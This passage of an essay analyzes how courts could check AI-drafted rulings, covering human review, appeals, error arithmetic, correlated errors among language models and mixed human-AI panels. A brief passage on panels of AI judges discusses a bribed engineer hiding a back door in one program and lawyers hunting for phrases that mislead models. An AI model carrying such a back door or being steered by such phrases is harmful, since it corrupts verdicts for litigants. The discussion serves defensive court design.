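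Recommendations can have a small effect on judges' decisions on average but a large one in close cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that it did so by reducing the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm had recommended release. This differs from automation bias, because the judge may have read the file carefully and still based the decision on the recommendation.

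The evidence that judges resist risk scores is only weak evidence that they would resist rulings drafted by an AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out tools that generate documents, and most of the scores they cover are simple formulas that add up a few facts about a defendant. A judge can easily set aside a score of 4 out of 6, but she may find it harder to reject five pages of fluent reasoning with citations, particularly if she would then have to write her own.

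### Human oversight as an excuse

A rule requiring people to check a machine's decisions can do harm if they are poor at checking, because it lets a government adopt a system that it would otherwise have to reject. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument after surveying 41 laws, policies and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasize the official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human review without defining it. Green found little evidence to support any of the three approaches. An official can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by approving the output without reviewing it, and people with real discretion usually override the machine in the wrong cases. Even explaining how the algorithm works can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

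Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the score might be inaccurate or biased, and that relying on it might deny defendants due process. But it allowed judges to consult the score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and received a written warning about its limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that must not change the sentence, and if it may change the sentence, the court's worries remain and judges have no reliable way to deal with them.

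Green also objects that the person who signs the decision is blamed for its mistakes, even with only four minutes per file, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it. The judges Albright studied, by contrast, seem to have used the algorithm to shield themselves from blame. A wronged litigant may find that the judge blames the software while the vendor blames the judge. There is some evidence that human review also makes people more willing to accept the technology. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research in which adding a human increased the use of an AI's advice but may have reduced accuracy.

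The best reply to Green is that his evidence comes mostly from predictions, which a reviewer cannot check. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will return to court, so she can only compare her own guess with the algorithm's. But much of what courts decide is about the past, where a reviewer can check the AI's claim against a document. When Worledge and colleagues gave students links to the documents, the students became more accurate and caught most of the AI's mistakes. Even for predictions, the Dane County judge and a few of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithms' scores.

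The reply narrows Green's argument but does not refute it. He proposes the published justification and public approval described earlier, along with evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, rather than asking courts to remove the human and trust the machine. The Los Angeles experiment is evidence of this kind. It would support using that tool for those debt cases, but not a rule that any AI is acceptable in any case if a judge signs at the end. Green's criticism is strongest where the AI's conclusion depends on judgment, such as whether a witness was honest or whether 20 days without hot water is a serious defect, because a link to the source will not show that such a conclusion is wrong.

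### Making the check work

One popular remedy is to have the human decide before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested it on 150 people in Spain who were not judges. Each read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants also saw a rating attributed to an AI, which was correct in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave the correct answer, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

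But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, and their accuracy fell to 43%. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the AI's answer at the start. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had the same result, with about 30% of each group getting all three of the misleading cases right after seeing the AI's answer. In the first experiment, only 17% of people adopted the AI's wrong answer, which suggests that many of the others chose "medium", an option a judge doesn't have when she must rule for one side.

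The order in which the judge and the AI answer matters less than what happens to the judge's first answer. If she can quietly revise it, much of the benefit of answering first disappears. A court could instead record her decision, compare it with the AI's, and send disagreements to a second person, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. A human would still have to decide every case in full, so the AI would save no time. The method therefore suits high-stakes cases, or a random sample of ordinary ones.

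Another remedy is for the AI to show the relevant passages without recommending an outcome. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students analyzed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that highlights catch more errors than a recommendation with sources. The Los Angeles tool gave its users both a recommendation and links, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the links. Highlights, like summaries, can also leave out evidence that matters, and the judge has less reason to suspect this when there is no wrong recommendation to alert her.

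A court could also plant known errors among the drafts to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. It is a reasonable guess that this would keep reviewers alert, but none of the studies described here tested that. Planting errors is more clearly useful for measuring how many a judge catches. If an AI errs in 5% of cases, a judge would have to read 1,000 drafts to meet 50 real errors, and the court wouldn't know which they were. If the court planted 50 errors and she caught 30, it could estimate her catch rate at 60%, give or take about 14 points. It would also need to count the good drafts she changed, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, and to make sure that no planted error ever reached a litigant.

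The simplest remedy is to give each reviewer fewer files. In a sample of about 90 requests for default judgments, the Los Angeles court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have defeated the claim. The law students without AI rejected 73% of cases with such defects. They had ten minutes instead of four, but they also had a checklist and fresh training, so the extra time explains only part of the difference. A court could adopt a checklist at almost no cost before it buys any AI.

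Reducing each reviewer's caseload requires either hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer files. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, built a mathematical model of the second option. One AI produces drafts, another screens them and sends back those it flags as faulty, and humans review the rest. Screening helps most when human time is the scarce resource, as it is in courts. If the drafting AI is the bottleneck, screening can slow everything down, because the screener also returns good drafts for unnecessary rework. The model measures how much work gets through but does not cover whether people who see mostly clean drafts stay alert. A screener built on the same AI model as the drafter may also miss the same errors.

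A court could use the time an AI saves for better checking. At four minutes each, 30,000 default requests take 2,000 hours a year. If staff saved the same 26% that the students did, the court would gain about 500 hours. It could use them to process the same requests with fewer people, or to double the time spent on 7,500 of the requests, starting with those in which the AI and the reviewer disagreed.

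## How should an appeal from a machine to a human judge work?

A judge who checks every draft spends most of her time on rulings that were already right. A court could instead let the AI's rulings take effect and have a human judge review only the ones that are appealed. This saves most of the reading, but it relies on the losing party to find any errors. How well it works depends on who appeals, what an appeal costs them, what the judge gets to read, and how much weight she gives the AI's ruling.

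### Who may appeal, and who does

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, legal journalist David Lat suggests that courts try letting an AI decide minor cases first if the parties consent, with the option to appeal to a human judge. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket in court and would have accepted an instant ruling from a "judge-bot" instead. He argues that human judges have biases and blind spots too, so AI rulings that are roughly as fair but faster and cheaper are worth exploring.

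Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil justice system in England and Wales, similarly suggested in a speech that injury claimants might prefer an AI's compensation figure now to a judge's nearly identical figure in two years, especially if they could still appeal to the judge (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). But in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) opposes imposing an AI's decision on anyone who has not given informed consent. European human rights law guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he doubts that an AI can ever be one. He leaves open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.

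There is a good case for keeping that appeal wherever the AI ruled without real consent, because the appeal is then the litigant's only chance of a human decision. Both sides would need the right to appeal, whereas a losing plaintiff in California's small-claims courts has no such right. Requiring consent also limits what we can learn from a pilot. Lat's pilot would attract people like Lat, who had little at stake and writes about courts for a living, and its results might not hold for a family facing eviction.

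Appeals can correct only the rulings that people appeal. Suppose that in the small-claims court with 10,000 cases and 500 wrong rulings, losers appeal 10% of the wrong rulings and 2% of the right ones. Human judges would then hear 240 appeals, 50 against wrong rulings and 190 against right ones. If they correct 80% of the wrong rulings they see and wrongly overturn 5% of the right ones, they fix 40 errors and add about 10. About 470 errors remain, 450 of them in cases that nobody appealed.

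Better judges would barely help, since even perfect ones would leave those 450. But if losers appealed 60% of the wrong rulings, the same imperfect judges would reduce the total to about 270. In general,

errors left = 500 × (1 − a × c) + 9,500 × b × s

where a and b are the shares of wrong and right rulings that losers appeal, and c and s are the shares of those that the judges correct and spoil. Starting from the first example, a ten-point rise in a removes 40 errors. A ten-point rise in c, the judges' skill at catching mistakes, removes five.

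There are few good figures on how often people without lawyers appeal, but default judgments suggest the rate could be low. In the Los Angeles default judgments that Worledge and colleagues audited, none of the debtors had responded to the lawsuit, even where a defect should have defeated the claim. Someone who ignored a lawsuit, or never received it, is unlikely to appeal the result.

Companies with good lawyers, by contrast, often do object. In American federal courts, a junior judge called a magistrate judge often recommends a ruling to a district judge, and the parties can object. The chief judge of Delaware's federal trial court complained that sending him such recommendations "inevitably results in objections". IP/DE's *Another Bite at the Apple* (2022) counted 56 decisions on objections in Delaware patent cases in 2021, and the objector won only eight (14%). In a small Virginia sample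 described by JD Supra, parties objected to 10 of 14 recommendations, and the judges rejected all nine objections they had decided. An appeal system that relies on complaints will therefore receive many from patent owners and very few from debtors.

### What an appeal should cost

A fee discourages weak appeals more than strong ones if losers can tell which kind they have. Suppose an appeal costs $225, counting California's $75 fee and $150 in lost wages. On the assumptions above, a loser who knows the ruling is wrong has an 80% chance of winning, so an appeal makes sense if more than about $280 is at stake. A loser who knows the ruling is right has a 5% chance and would need more than $4,500 at stake. In a patent dispute over $10 million, a 5% chance is worth $500,000, which helps explain why the parties always object.

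But many people who lose a small claim can't tell whether the ruling was right. If they know only that the AI errs in 5% of cases, their chance of winning an appeal is about 9%, and appealing isn't worthwhile for claims under about $2,600. Abolishing the fee would lower that threshold only to about $1,700, while a clear explanation that revealed the mistake would lower it to $280.

People who lose seldom get such an explanation today. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for overseeing government agencies that use AI, describes form letters that leave people unsure why they lost, what evidence would help and how to appeal. An AI could cheaply write a specific explanation for each person. In the eviction case, it might tell the tenant that she lost because she had no receipt for May's rent. It might add that a written acknowledgment from the manager would count as proof,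 and she has one on her phone. The proposal also calls for safeguards against explanations written to discourage appeals, since the agency would be explaining its own decision.

The court should then require little evidence before it opens a review. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and requires only a serious possibility of error to start one. The tenant's screenshot would easily meet that standard. A judge could decide later whether it proves that she paid.

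Chatbots can write an appeal in a minute, which makes appeals cheaper to prepare whatever fee the court charges. Vos believes that almost every litigant in Britain now consults a chatbot before seeing a lawyer. He reports that more people are bringing cases and that those without lawyers often file better arguments than before, which he sees as improved access to justice. Chatbots will mostly increase appeals against wrong rulings if they advise users accurately when an appeal is hopeless, but if they encourage everyone to appeal, the court could face thousands of appeals against correct rulings.

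### What the judge should read

The court must decide whether the losing party can add evidence on appeal. When an AI rules on uploaded files, a tenant has one chance to guess which of her messages matter. If she leaves out an important one and the appeal uses only those files, the judge won't see it either. People without lawyers should be able to add evidence. A company with lawyers has less excuse for leaving something out, and if it could add evidence freely, it might use the AI's ruling to test its case before the appeal.

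The judge also needs a record of what the AI did. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) recommends keeping a log that the parties and appeal courts can examine, and having a human judge reconsider an issue in full when a party challenges the AI's reasoning on it. Courts would have to write access to the log into their contracts with software suppliers, because a supplier may treat the details as a trade secret. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record and the provider must have no say over whether a review takes place.

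The parties need the AI's reasons so that they know what to challenge. It is less clear whether the judge should see them, because she may defer to them too readily (automation bias). The court cannot hide the outcome from her, since only the loser appeals. But she could record a provisional decision before reading the AI's reasons, which would take little extra time if she had to decide the case afresh anyway.

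The human judge should also treat the AI's reasons as an argument for the result, because they may not describe how the AI reached it. Volokh accepts this limitation in his proposed AI judge, but points out that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another.

### How much weight the AI's ruling should carry

Appeal courts defer to trial judges on the facts partly because trial judges find facts every day and repeating their work is expensive. They also defer because trial judges watched the witnesses, but that reason does not apply to an AI that decided on documents, and it may be weak even for humans. In a 2013 essay, Pierce criticized six federal appeals courts for forbidding district judges to reject a magistrate judge's finding of fact without holding a new hearing. He cited studies that consistently found that watching witnesses does not help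 people judge whether to believe them. If so, an AI and a human appeal judge who read the same transcript both miss little, and the human's main reason to defer to the AI is the expense of repeating its work.

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, sees a strong argument for extending de novo review to findings of fact and rulings on evidence. He also questions whether higher courts should still defer on damages. A human judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, and a higher court can test that explanation. Schlegel argues that a higher court can't do this when nobody can see how an AI weighed the evidence or whether its training data were biased.

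His question is partly about who has the right to decide. If only a human judge has that right, de novo review gives the losing party a decision from someone entitled to make it, however accurate the AI was. Whether it also reduces errors depends on who appeals. Suppose judges who review deferentially, changing only clear errors, correct 50% of the wrong rulings they see and wrongly change 1% of the right ones. The table compares them with the de novo judges, who correct 80% and wrongly change 5%. Without appeals, there would be 500 errors.

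| Rulings that losers appeal | Number of appeals | Errors left, de novo | Errors left, deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wrong, 2% of right | 240 | 470 | 477 |
| 60% of wrong, 2% of right | 490 | 270 | 352 |
| 60% of wrong, 50% of right | 5,050 | 498 | 398 |
| All | 10,000 | 575 | 345 |

De novo review does better when losers mostly appeal wrong rulings. When they appeal almost everything, it does little good or makes matters worse, because judges who reconsider thousands of correct rulings from scratch wrongly overturn hundreds of them. With these numbers, it does more harm than good when fewer than about 12% of the appeals concern wrong rulings. The 14% success rate in Delaware suggests that a real court could be close to that point.

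Schlegel acknowledges that his proposal would probably give appeal courts more work. At two hours per appeal, 490 appeals would take 980 hours, and 5,050 would take more than 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six judges. A court without six spare judges would probably keep the rule that judges must decide afresh but spend less time reading each appeal. Vos predicts that a judge given 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them because of pressure on time and money. Judges would then be deferring to the AI despite the rule.

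Another difficulty is that Schlegel would apply de novo review to any decision that AI assisted, which might include a ruling by a trial judge who used a chatbot to summarize one exhibit. This would encourage losing parties to allege that AI was involved, and judges to hide its use or avoid useful tools. The rule is much easier to apply where the AI openly made the first decision. De novo review is the better default in those cases, as long as the court can keep appeals selective through good explanations and an early screening that quickly removes hopeless ones.

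### The agentic referee

In *The agentic referee*, Karin Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge, proposes a procedure in which lawyers on both sides do much of the checking. Her example is a dispute over discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents from the other. In her former department, the first open hearing date for a motion was more than four months away. Under her proposal, the parties could agree to send the dispute to an AI instead. The AI would receive the same papers as the judge, work through each request, and propose rulings with reasons. Both sides would see exactly what it wrote and could object to any part, and the judge would decide the challenged issues independently.

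Suppose the parties dispute 100 requests, and each takes a judge ten minutes to decide. Deciding them all would take her about 17 hours. If the lawyers objected to only 12 of the AI's rulings, reviewing those would take her two hours, and she would have arguments from lawyers paid to find the mistakes.

The proposal may conflict with California's rules on generative AI, which call for "reasonable steps" to verify its output. If a judge had to check all the rulings before the parties saw them, most of the savings would disappear. Schwartz argues that it would be enough to vet the tool beforehand, let both sides look for errors and have a judge decide every objection. California's code of judicial ethics also forbids judges to give up personal responsibility for deciding a case. But the state already lets parties agree to have a human referee decide, which can take more of the decision away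 from the judge than her proposal would.

The magistrate judge system is the closest working model. Under Section 636 of the federal judicial code, a party has 14 days to object to a magistrate judge's recommendation. The district judge must decide the disputed parts de novo and may take more evidence or send the matter back with instructions. If nobody objects, the judge need only check for clear error on the face of the record, according to the official note reproduced in Justia's *Rule 73*. A party who doesn't object may also lose the right to appeal. Schwartz describes no check on rulings that neither side challenges, so failing to object would have even greater consequences in her version.

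De novo review of magistrate judges' recommendations can also weaken in practice. Some trial judges in the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two nearby states, had been giving it only to objections that raised new arguments. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Expands District Court Review of Magistrate Judge Report and Recommendations* reports that the appeals court ended the practice and required de novo review of every part that a party challenges specifically and on time. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a judge has complied, because a judge who signs without reading the file produces the same order as one who reads it and agrees. A ruling from the District of Arizona quotes an older decision in which another appeals court saw "no reason to infer abdication from adoption", which is fair to judges who do read the file.

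Schwartz limits her proposal to parties with lawyers of roughly equal ability and reserves the most serious penalties for a human judge. Those limits are sensible, but they exclude most of the people in small-claims and eviction courts. The agentic referee would work best where both sides already know how to object. For everyone else, a court would need to help losing parties who want to appeal, or to check decisions even when nobody complains.

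### When the AI belongs to a government agency

Posner and Saran suggest modeling human review of AI rulings on the way courts review decisions by government agencies. This would provide plenty of experience to draw on, since the U.S. Social Security Administration alone decides millions of disability claims a year. But it would also lead judges to defer to the AI a good deal. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of the law, but Miller (2026) points out in *To Defer or Not to Defer* that the Court did not address findings of fact.

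Judges therefore still review an agency's factual findings under one of two deferential standards. Niesel (2024), in *Arbitrary and Capricious x Artificial Intelligence*, explains that findings from formal hearings must be supported by "substantial evidence", while those from informal procedures must not be "arbitrary and capricious". According to the Ninth Circuit's guidance to its judges, a court applying the second standard checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided clear error, but may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's.

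This kind of review depends on the agency's stated reasons, and an AI can produce reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (Leis, 2023) argues that judges can't evaluate an AI adjudicator's reasoning as they do a human hearing officer's, so they will need a new standard for its findings of fact. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) describes an algorithm, commissioned by Arkansas in 2016, that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who met the patient would have seen that mistake, but a hidden factor such as race would be harder to find, particularly if the supplier kept the training data secret.

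Human officials can also hide their real reasons, and courts usually respond by checking whether they followed proper procedures. The Regulatory Review's essay argues against treating AI the same way. Officials swear an oath, and whistleblower and open-records laws encourage them to be candid, but these safeguards don't apply to AI. Agencies also have to use imperfect people, but they don't have to use AI.

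Courts have less trouble when the government's purpose is unlawful. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities ended more than 1,400 grants after officials used ChatGPT to find material related to diversity. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in May 2026 that the terminations were unconstitutional and that the officials directing them had no authority to do so. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes her description of ChatGPT as "the Government's chosen instrument", and she found that using it did not excuse the government's conduct. She could rule on those grounds without knowing how ChatGPT had reached its answers. The amputee's case is harder because Arkansas was entitled to assess patients' needs, and the mistake was in how the algorithm did it.

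*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a standard called "deference to audit". An agency would keep a file on each AI system covering its data, its error rates for different groups, stress-test results and every change to the model. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met the required standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The agency would have to give public notice of any update that significantly changed outcomes, such as a new version that began ruling for companies more often.

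The proposal suits errors that recur, because a court that orders an agency to fix its software improves every later decision. It does much less for one patient, since an audit could correctly find that the software was right 95% of the time and the amputee would still have lost her care. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also warns that organizations can earn deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. Courts could use audits to decide whether an agency may keep using a system, but a person who loses benefits should still be able to have a human read the file.

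### Could another AI hear the appeal?

Volokh suggests that appeals might be unnecessary if AI judges became good enough, because there is little point in having "much the same AI program" review its own work. Running the model again would catch some random errors. But if 300 of the court's 500 wrong rulings came from misreading the rule on rental deposits, the model would probably misread the rule again in all 300.

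Volokh answers that a different AI might still be useful, because one design might be best at applying law and another at developing it. He also suggests that governments encourage competing designs of AI judges. He takes this idea from engineering, where separately written programs do the same task so that a flaw in one need not affect the others. Today's models may be less independent than this requires, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

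An AI reviewer can read every case without waiting for an appeal, which gives it a large advantage over a human. Suppose a second AI reads all 10,000 rulings and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If the court let it change those rulings itself, it would fix 400 errors and create 475 new ones. Suppose instead that it only sent the 875 flagged cases to human judges, who corrected 80% of the wrong rulings and wrongly changed 5% of the right ones, as before. About 204 errors would then remain, fewer than the 270 left when losers appeal 60% of the wrong rulings, and the review would also help people who would never have appealed. At two hours each, the flagged cases would take 1,750 hours, or about a year's work for one judge.

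The result depends heavily on the second AI making different mistakes from the first. If it shared the misreading about deposits, it would flag none of those 300 cases, and about 396 errors would remain. Before buying the second system, a court could give both AIs old cases with known answers and count how often both got the same case wrong.

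## What happens when humans and machines vote on the same panel?

An AI that checks another AI's rulings is useful only if it makes different mistakes. The members of a mixed panel of humans and AI systems also need to make different mistakes, because a vote corrects one member's mistake only if most of the others don't share it.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three members each decide correctly with probability p and make their mistakes independently. The chance that the majority is right is

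p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p³ is the chance that all three are right and 3p²(1 − p) is the chance that exactly two are. This is the smallest case of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If p is 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, so three fairly good judges do about as well as one very good one.

If an AI that is right 90% of the time replaces one of the three, the figure rises to 92.8%. But if two copies of that AI sit with one human, the panel is right only 90% of the time, the same as the AI alone, because the copies always vote together and the human's vote never changes the result.

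Human members can also make a panel less accurate than the AI alone. Two humans who are each right 80% of the time improve on the AI only if it is right less than about 94% of the time. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a panel with those two humans would be right only 95% of the time. A court might accept that loss to keep humans in control, but it should know about the loss when it decides.

All these figures depend on the votes being independent, which a secret ballot doesn't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they see the same evidence, think in the same concepts or sit in the same hot room. Suppose the building manager who took the tenant's cash denies it under oath and lies well. Each judge might then be right only 40% of the time and a majority of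 three only 35% of the time, so adding judges would make the result worse.

### How often do different AIs make the same mistake?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when competing companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a court that bought the two best models might get less independence than it expected.

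Most lawsuits have a winner and a loser, so two wrong votes usually match anyway. What matters more to a court is how often the models are wrong in the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. (A judge does something similar when she asks whether a document supports a claim.) The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent voters the panel was worth:

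effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always err together. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Three such models would be worth 1.7.

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. Independent models of the same ability would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People were more varied, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, which supports keeping humans on the panel. Judges with similar training might be worth fewer independent votes.

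Buying from different developers helps less than one would hope. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven, the panel's worth fell to 1.9 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit is small. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, the chance that both are wrong is

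e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Researchers tested 15 models from five families, partly by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one such method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that share rose slightly.

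By this formula, two of the imaginary AIs that each err in 10% of cases would both be wrong in 4.2% of cases at a correlation of 0.36, and in 3.3% at 0.26. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the figure to 2%. A court should therefore choose models first for their accuracy and then for how much they differ from each other.

The table applies these correlations to a panel of two AIs, each right 90% of the time, and one human who is right 80% of the time and errs independently of them.

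| The two AIs | Majority is right | Human's vote decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 90.0% | Never |
| Same family (correlation 0.36) | 93.5% | 12% of cases |
| Different families (correlation 0.26) | 94.0% | 13% of cases |
| Fully independent | 95.4% | 18% of cases |

A panel of one AI and two humans was right 92.8% of the time. Replacing one of the humans with an AI from another model family would raise accuracy by about one percentage point, but the two AIs would then decide 87% of the cases, whatever the remaining human voted.

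### Volokh's panel of programs

Volokh proposes a panel with no humans for the factual questions that juries now decide. Requiring several jurors to agree makes a wild verdict less likely. He would reproduce this safeguard by choosing several good programs from competing vendors and accepting their answer if they were unanimous or reached a supermajority.

If three AIs were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, they would all be wrong in only one case in 1,000. Tests suggest that real models would do considerably worse. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can produce the right answer if no member has it. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models erred together predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% rate is imprecise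 because it rests on only 17 problems. The pool included weak models as well as leading ones, which makes the result more striking, since one correct answer from any of the 67 would have been enough. On tasks with checkable answers, Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

Unanimity among programs is therefore weaker evidence than unanimity among jurors appears to be. Disagreement is more useful, because it can show which cases to send to a human. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when anyone dissented, so a court could let the programs decide the cases they agree on and have a human decide the rest. With two AIs from different families, the human would get about 1,330 of 10,000 cases. The results would be the same as for the mixed panel in the table, which is right 94% of the time, but the human would read only the cases their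 vote would decide. In about 330 cases, both programs would still be wrong and no human would review the decision.

A court could find some of the mistakes that programs share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each program about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two programs both accept that the tenant paid May's rent and also that she didn't, each has made a mistake. But the test misses programs that are consistently wrong, and these are the most likely to persuade a judge.

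Volokh's proposal is stronger as a protection against tampering. A bribed engineer who hid a back door in one program would control only one vote, and the court could replace that program with a rival. Similar errors across the programs don't weaken this argument much, because a security failure at one vendor need not occur at the others. But separate vendors offer less protection against lawyers who search for phrases that mislead a model, because a phrase that misleads one might mislead others trained on similar text.

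### How colleagues change a judge's vote

Human judges on a panel aren't independent either. They discuss the case, and each knows that a colleague may publish a dissent. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, compared similar American appeals and found that male judges were more likely to rule for the plaintiff in sex discrimination cases if a woman sat with them. They found no such effect in most other areas of law, which suggests that a judge influences her colleagues most when she brings something they lack.

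A colleague can also make judges follow the law more closely. *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Cross and Tiller, 1998) examines cases in the federal appeals court in Washington where precedent required judges to defer to a government agency. Panels were more likely to follow the precedent against their political leanings if a president of the other party had appointed one of the three judges. Cross and Tiller compared that judge to a whistleblower, because a dissent would expose the majority's disobedience.

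An AI might play the same role. In Posner and Saran's war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o never freed the likable officer when precedent favored convicting him, while most of the human judges did. Two judges tempted to ignore precedent would know that the AI, as the third member, was likely to cite it. But judges may care less about an objection from a machine than one from a colleague, and neither study tested that.

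Agreement after discussion is hard to interpret. Volokh notes that about half of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinions are unanimous. That could mean the law was clear, the justices persuaded one another, or some of them didn't think a dissent was worth the trouble.

Discussion doesn't necessarily make a group more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read a debate between two AIs about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology and choose the correct statement. Reading the debate helped. Among those who then discussed the question in small groups, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Counting their separate votes instead gave 62.5%.

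Discussion sometimes made AI panels less accurate. One experiment used panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and some copies were instructed to begin with a false belief about the topic. When the panel had to reach a consensus, members in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for members of the majority, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When consensus was not required, minority members who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong.

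Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of copies of the same model did not improve. Different models may therefore help more in a discussion than in a simple vote, because one of them can offer an argument that the others missed. However, the mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the improvement.

### When the group does worse than its best member

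Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed more than 100 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was. Their 2026 review, *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People working with an AI beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the better of the two alone.

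These experiments vary widely, and most studied people and AI working together rather than voting. But voting has the same weakness, because a good member gains little from colleagues who can outvote it when it is right, as with the AI at 97%. Encouragingly for courts, the 2026 review found that groups did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't establish that the division of work was the cause.

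Carro and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in which AIs deliberated with a human as members of the same group. Each person discussed the question with two AIs, each assigned to defend a different answer. People's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. Making AI members seem more human may not help either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who consulted a panel of three AI advisers with names, faces and a conversational style were no more accurate than people who consulted plain ones, whether they were predicting reoffending, income or the outcome of a date. The groups were small, with about 30 people per task.

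### A full vote

Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time has a full vote alongside two human judges who are each right 80% of the time. The judges decide the case whenever they agree, so the AI's vote is decisive only when they split, which happens in 32% of cases. If nobody sees another member's vote before casting their own, the judges outvote the AI in 64% of the cases it gets wrong.

Human panel members may follow a machine's mistaken vote if they see it before casting their own. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, volunteers did much worse on a misleading case if they saw the AI's rating before answering. Experts are vulnerable too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

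Suppose that each judge who would have disagreed with the AI adopts its view half the time. The two judges would still hold two of the panel's three seats, but they would outvote the AI in only 16% of the cases it gets wrong. The panel's overall accuracy would fall from 92.8% to 90.7%, barely better than the AI alone.

Judges may defer to the AI less than that. The risk score in Dane County changed fewer than a fifth of the bail decisions that would otherwise have differed from its recommendation. At that rate, the two judges would outvote a wrong AI 43% of the time. Sealing the votes takes almost no effort, so a court has little reason to show its judges the AI's vote just to find out which figure applies to them.

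### A tie-breaking vote

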